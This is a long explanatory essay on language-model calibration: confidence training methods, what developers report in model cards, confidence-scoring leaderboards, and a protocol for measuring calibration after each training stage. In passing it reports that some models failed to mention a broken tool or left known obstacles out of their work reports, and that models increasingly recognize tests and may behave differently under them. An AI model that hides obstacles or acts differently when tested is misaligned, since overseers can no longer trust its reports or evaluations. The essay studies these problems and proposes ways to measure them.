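A model could earn a good calibration reward by recognizing types of questions that it usually gets right, without any sense of whether it knows a particular answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested for such a sense in 2022. The researchers drew 30 answers to each trivia question from a 52-billion-parameter model and trained an added output, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict the share that were right. They then compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the output had learned something about the model as well as the difficulty of the questions.

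When trained only on trivia, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. It was far too low on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where its AUROC was 0.606. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853. On GSM8K, which was in neither training set, the broader training changed the error from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence.

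The newer methods have the same weakness. On SimpleQA, where Finlay and colleagues' smaller model was right only 5% of the time, its average confidence was about 60% after RLCR and 35% after CALIBER. Confidence was lower than on mathematics but still far too high. Damani and colleagues found a related inconsistency when they sampled several answers to each question. Only one answer can be right, so the confidences in the different answers should total at most 100%. For RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar tests.

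Yax and colleagues (2026) find that trained confidence tracks accuracy near the training data but tracks answer consistency elsewhere. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake. If a model gives the same wrong name nine times out of ten and its confidence follows consistency, it will be about 90% confident in that name.

A low ECE on one unfamiliar test can hide this. Every model in Damani and colleagues' study was right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA. The correctness-only model's stated confidence is between 85% and 100% for nearly every answer, so it appeared well calibrated there by coincidence.

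### Whether the repair lasts

Most of these experiments end with the calibration training, so they don't test whether the model stays calibrated if a developer later trains it for other purposes. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, in which Wang and colleagues trained a confidence estimator early in Olmo 3's pretraining and found that it still worked well on the final checkpoint.

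That study tracked pretraining, where the objective stays the same. A later round of DPO or correctness-only RL would change the objective and could push confidence back up. Testing this would require further training an RLCR-trained model with an ordinary preference or correctness reward and measuring its confidence at intervals.

Training calibration last can work less well than training it together with correctness. Damani and colleagues took a model that had finished correctness-only RL and used the Brier reward to train only its analysis and stated confidence. This reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53. RLCR, which trained answers and confidence together from the base model, had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. The researchers suggest that correctness-only RL may leave a model's outputs too uniform for further RL to work well.

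## What developers report at release, and whether they should measure calibration after every stage

To choose among these repairs, a developer has to know whether a model is miscalibrated and which stage caused it. Few developers publish evidence that they check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine releases: GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Olmo 3. All nine report results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reports calibration. The review is meant only as an illustration, and several of these models now have successors, but it covers open and closed developers in both the United States and China. The only exception it names is the 2023 GPT-4 report, which includes plots of calibration before and after post-training.

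### What recent release documents measure instead

Developers describe a new model and how they tested it in system cards and model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported an error. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error in its response, and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

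Neither number uses the model's confidence, so neither measures Astra's calibration. OpenAI also compares Astra with an earlier product rather than with an earlier stage of Astra's own training. It warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are unusually difficult. Choosing conversations in which older models went wrong may also favor a new model, which has no particular reason to fail on the same ones. OpenAI has kept this test in later documents, and it is the only entry under "Hallucinations" in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

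The section on deception in Astra's card comes closer to testing expressed uncertainty. In one test, the model gets a task that requires a web search, but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count admitting a limitation, like hedging and refusing, as a behavioral expression of confidence, but it doesn't yield a probability to compare with accuracy. Such progress can also reverse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, according to the next card, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

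Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests of hallucination, resistance to false premises, and whether the model gives in under pressure. It defines calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model could meet this standard of conduct by hedging in the right places, and nobody would know whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

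Google's documents have drawn criticism for reporting less than this. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* contrasts the company with Anthropic and OpenAI. When Mashable asked about the missing hallucination data, a Google spokesperson described how the company measures helpfulness, tone and sycophancy, and called improving factuality an ongoing scientific effort. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a card for the Gemini 4 family that covers Gemini 4 Argon and was updated on October 13, 2026.

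The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 report has no calibration results, but the institute releases the checkpoints from each stage, so other people can measure calibration themselves. Wang and colleagues did this for Olmo 3's pretraining, and Tan and colleagues did it for the post-training stages of Olmo 2. Outside researchers cannot do this for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

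### Hallucination rates

Outside testers can measure finished models without a developer's help. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and is the share of them on which it gave a wrong answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions} - \text{right answers}}.$$

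Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, meaning that it answered wrongly, instead of declining, on 91% of the questions it didn't get right. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* cautions that this doesn't mean 91% of all its answers were false. If a model with that rate gets 55 of 100 questions right, it answers about 41 wrongly and declines four.

The rate describes a model's decision to answer, which is separate from its confidence in its answers. Two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, show how much the decision and the confidence can differ.

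| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Stated confidence in every answer | Hallucination rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | None |
| Model B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 99% | 25% | 13 points |

Model A is perfectly calibrated even though it has the worst possible hallucination rate. Model B declines most of the questions it would get wrong, which is valuable, but 14% of its answers are wrong and it assigns 99% confidence to all of them.

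The rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Its rate is 50%. If further training teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it will get 70 right and 25 wrong, and decline five. Its rate will rise to 83%, even though it makes no more errors than before. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model tested on AA-Omniscience but ranked only 15th for avoiding hallucination. This effect might partly explain the difference.

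A developer that wants to know whether a training stage has taught a model to guess should track both the share of questions the model leaves unattempted and the number it answers wrong. The most serious problem in Zeng and colleagues' reasoning models showed up in the number of unattempted questions. But neither count replaces a measure of calibration.

### A leaderboard that scores confidence

On November 8, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a second version of its Decision Index, which does use confidence. The index mainly ranks decision models, which are fast, cheap models that choose an answer and give it a probability. An application acts on the answer if the probability is above some threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. With p as the probability of the chosen answer and c equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, each question scores

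$$50 \times \bigl(1 + c - (p - c)^2\bigr).$$

Averaged over a test, this score equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). It is a rescaled version of the RLCR reward from Damani and colleagues, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities.

Artificial Analysis describes the score as the average payoff over all possible thresholds. One way to see this is to let an application with threshold t gain 1 − t by acting on a right answer, lose t by acting on a wrong one, and get nothing for passing the case on. These are the payoffs from Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule, multiplied by 1 − t. The application acts whenever t is below p, so its average payoff over thresholds from 0 to 1 is

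$$\int_0^p (c - t)\,dt = cp - \frac{p^2}{2}.$$

Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives the published formula. A developer who will use only one threshold, such as 95%, may prefer a different model from the one that ranks first.

| Model | Decision Index | Documents with all 15 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | 77 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | 76 | 86% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 73 | 63% |
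| GLiDE v1.2 | 73 | 62% |

The first two are general language models and cost much more to run. A million tasks cost $1,530 with GPT-6 Luna and $102 with Drex Max. The last column comes from AA-Paperclip, a private test that makes up 30% of the index and has 15 questions about each of 1,500 documents.

Confidence affects the ranking. GLiDE has a higher average accuracy than Drex Max over the whole index (60 against 58), but Drex Max is very slightly ahead when the score includes confidence. On AA-Paperclip, Clef got 36% of documents entirely right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%, yet both score about 54.5 because Celeris-1.1 Decision has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.27).

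Artificial Analysis attributes the tie to Celeris's better calibration, but that explains only part of it. The Brier score's uncertainty term, a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, is 0.23 for Clef and 0.18 for Celeris, so about 0.05 of the 0.12 difference comes from Celeris being wrong more consistently. The rest reflects better confidence estimates. Clef's Brier score is worse than the 0.23 it would get by giving every document a probability of 36%, its accuracy, while Celeris's score is better than the 0.18 it would get by doing the same with its own accuracy.

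AA-Paperclip calculates a model's confidence in a document by multiplying its 15 answer probabilities, so small errors in them compound. Drex Max gets 97% of individual answers right and 63% of documents entirely right, which matches 0.97 to the fifteenth power. If a model with that accuracy gave each answer a probability of 99%, its confidence in the document would be 86%, which is 23 points too high.

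The Decision Score still mostly measures accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% scores 74.5. If it always reports 95% instead, it scores 71.4, so 25 points of overconfidence lowers its score by only about three points. It still outscores a calibrated model that always reports 60%, which gets 68. Readers need the accuracy and the Brier score separately to judge calibration. Another 15% of the index comes from AA-Symmetry, which tests whether a model gives equivalent questions the same answers and probabilities. Mammoth 27B, which scores 72 on the index, does very well on AA-Symmetry partly by consistently answering "I don't know".

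### What measuring every stage would add

Tests of a finished model can show that it is overconfident, but not which training stage made it so. The invented results below are for four checkpoints of one model. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Stage checkpoint | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 61% | 1 | 0.80 |
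| Instruction tuning | 62% | 68% | 6 | 0.80 |
| Preference optimization | 63% | 79% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning RL | 76% | 86% | 10 | 0.66 |

Most of the ten-point gap at the last checkpoint appeared during preference optimization, so the preference data and the reward model are the first places to look. The gap shrank during reasoning RL, but a developer that measured only the last checkpoint might blame that stage because it was the most recent.

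During reasoning RL, accuracy rose by 13 points and confidence by seven, which narrowed the gap between them, but AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.66. The model's confidence became less useful for finding errors even though its ECE probably improved. Ma and colleagues' run on Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern: ECE fell, and AUROC for stated confidence dropped almost to chance.

Measuring calibration after every stage shows the developer which stage changed it, but not what within that stage caused the change. To find the cause, the developer would still have to retrain from the previous checkpoint with one thing changed, though this takes much less compute when they know which checkpoint to start from.

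Damani and colleagues' calibration training improved AUROC much less when it followed RL that rewarded only correctness than when the model learned correctness and calibration together. A developer that discovers a calibration problem just before release may therefore have only the weaker repair left, or a temperature adjustment, which can't restore a lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

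Developers need to measure calibration after every stage because the effect of training varies with the data, the starting model and the kind of confidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on questions like those in the tests greatly improved calibration, and reasoning RL has usually lowered ECE by raising accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's argument that standard training will keep degrading calibration until developers treat it as a main evaluation criterion is therefore too strong as a general claim. Their case for measurement doesn't depend on it, because if every stage reliably did the same damage, developers could correct for it without measuring.

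### A workable protocol

Developers already have most of what they need to measure calibration on questions with checkable answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, most benchmarks in current technical reports already mark each answer right or wrong. The experiments described so far suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose a fixed set of questions that no training stage uses. Include exam questions, short factual questions and mathematics, and some subjects far from the training data, because repaired calibration often fails there.
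2. Save a checkpoint after pretraining, after midtraining and after each post-training stage, and give all of them the same questions.
3. Record token-probability, sampling-based and stated confidence separately, and never average them together.
4. Give every checkpoint the same plain prompt with the same solved examples. Then test the post-trained checkpoints again with their chat template.
5. Report accuracy, average confidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for each checkpoint, along with the number of questions it declined.
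6. Check a sample of the supposed errors by hand, since faulty grading looks like overconfidence.

Developers also need to record the evaluation settings. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after discovering that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. Either kind of mistake could create a difference between two stages that training did not cause.

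Questions with several valid answers need a separate label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge. Standard calibration scores treat both alike, but only the second kind shrinks when a model learns more. A training stage that made a model more confident in its answers to ambiguous questions would do harm even if accuracy on other questions improved.

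Sampling takes the most compute. Twenty samples for each of 1,000 questions at five checkpoints come to 100,000 responses, which may be long for a reasoning model. Using fewer samples adds noise, and even with 20, the estimated frequency of an answer that the model gives 70% of the time will typically be off by about ten percentage points. The noise spreads out the confidences and makes them worse at ranking answers, so the number of samples should be the same at every checkpoint. A developer could sample on a random subset of the questions and measure the other two kinds of confidence on all of them.

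### How many questions are enough

The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of measured accuracy is largest when accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 questions, it is √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about three points either way. At 90% accuracy, the same number of questions gives a standard error of 0.9 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point at 50% accuracy takes 10,000 questions.

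Comparing checkpoints on the same questions is more precise than these numbers suggest, because difficult questions are difficult for both. Only the questions on which the result changed contribute to the difference. If g questions go from wrong to right and l go from right to wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g - l)^2}{n}}.$$

In Wang and colleagues' test of the smaller Olmo 3 model, g was 527, l was 226 and n was 4,960. Accuracy therefore rose by 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. With two separate sets of 4,960 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.0.

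ECE needs more care because noise pushes it upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, and its confidences fall evenly into ten bins of 100. Its measured ECE will still average about 0.03, so an ECE of 0.03 on such a test is no evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 questions, this average falls to 0.01. To estimate the uncertainty in a change between checkpoints, a developer can repeatedly resample the questions with replacement, recompute both checkpoints' scores on each sample, and see how much the difference varies. This works better for the Brier score than for ECE because resampling doesn't remove ECE's upward bias.

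None of these error bars covers the variation between training runs. A stage that raised the gap by four points might raise it by two or six if the developer repeated it with a different random seed.

A test of this size also can't measure rare events. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that AI agents can take actions to which they assign very low probabilities, and that standard calibration scores won't detect this. If a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 attempts, it will most likely not take it in a test of 1,000 questions.

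### Objections

Users see only the final model, so its calibration matters most to them. If a developer can make only one measurement, it should be of the final model, with the prompts and the kind of confidence that users will see. But developers don't always discard intermediate checkpoints. They use models to judge responses, generate training data and select examples, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that each of these practices goes wrong when the model's confidence is misleading. An overconfident judge produces biased rankings, which the next model may then learn from. When companies release base models, outside developers also use a model from an earlier stage.

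The choice of prompt is a more serious problem. No prompt suits base models and chat models equally well, and Kim and Kang's results show how much the choice matters. Testing the post-trained model with and without its template, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a plain prompt may be unlike those used in chat training. A small difference in calibration between a base model and its instruction-tuned successor is therefore unreliable. Prompts are much less of a problem when comparing later stages, because the checkpoints after instruction tuning, preference optimization and reasoning RL can all take the same chat prompt.

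The measures can also disagree. In Olmo 2, token-probability confidence became worse calibrated on TriviaQA after each later stage while stated confidence became better calibrated. Both are still worth measuring because different people depend on them. A company that routes questions by token probability would want to know about the decline, and someone reading a stated percentage benefits from the improvement. The main danger is selective reporting, because with three kinds of confidence, several scores and several tests, a developer can nearly always find one combination that improved. Naming the main measure before training starts would prevent this.

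Publishing a score gives developers a reason to game it, and ECE is easy to game because a model can score well by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge this weakness but still want every benchmark table to include a calibration score, and they consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. If the tables added only ECE, they would reward this strategy. The Brier score and AUROC together would be harder to game.

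Developers can train on questions that resemble the test even when it uses proper scores. Keeping the questions secret helps. Artificial Analysis now bases 45% of its index on private data, up from 25%, and varies the wording of the "I don't know" option so that a model can't succeed by learning one phrase. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests only after Astra had finished training. But models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A request to state confidence as a percentage is easy to recognize as a test, so a model might be more careful there than in ordinary conversation. Tests should therefore also include ordinary requests in which the user never mentions confidence, and a grader should record how certain each response sounds.

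Finally, competitors could learn something about how a developer trains its models from results for every stage. They could infer the number of stages from the number of checkpoints, and a jump in mathematics accuracy might suggest what one stage contained. A developer with this concern could still measure calibration after every stage and publish less detail. It could publish results for the base and final models only, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in a report that withheld the model's data and training method. It could also publish changes in calibration without naming the stages, or let an independent evaluator examine the stage results under a confidentiality agreement and publish a summary.

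### Monitoring, publication and release thresholds

Three policies could follow from this, and they need different amounts of evidence. A developer that monitors calibration internally only has to believe that the information is worth the computing time. It can use measures that suit its own models and change them if they prove unhelpful. The case for monitoring calibration after every stage is already strong, because some stages have produced large effects in controlled experiments and a late repair can fail to restore discrimination.

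Published calibration results have to help people outside the company, who need measures they can compare across models. Such measures exist for short answers, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, but not for long free-form answers, because there is no agreement on how to define either their correctness or the model's confidence in them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that leaderboards add a calibration column now for the tasks where the measures work, and that reviewers of research papers treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in method. They also want researchers in each field to adapt the idea to their own tasks. In machine translation, for example, researchers can already predict the quality of a translation without a reference version, and that prediction provides a confidence signal. Results for the final model would be enough for most users. Results from each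 training stage are mainly useful to researchers, who could use them to test whether findings from 8-billion-parameter models hold for much larger ones.

A release threshold, which would block models whose calibration is too poor, needs much more support. Developers do block models on other grounds. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before the company made it widely available to its own staff. Those tests concern conduct such as getting around security restrictions, where a single failure can be serious. But the seriousness of an ECE of 0.10 depends on how the model is used. It might be harmless in a brainstorming tool and dangerous in one that suggests drug doses.

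A threshold would also have to allow for measurement error. If the limit were an ECE of 0.05 on 1,000 questions, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above 0.025. A developer could also meet the limit by making the model worse, for instance by training it to give the same cautious confidence for every answer. A strict limit might also lead to fewer right answers, since RLCR usually lowered accuracy slightly on the kinds of questions used in training, although it raised average accuracy on Damani and colleagues' six other tests. A limit makes more sense for a particular use, set by whoever knows how much harm a confident mistake would do there. A hospital might require that at least 98% of the answers a model gives with 99% confidence be right on the hospital's own questions. With 1,000 such answers, the standard error on that share would be about 0.4 points, small enough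 to enforce the rule.
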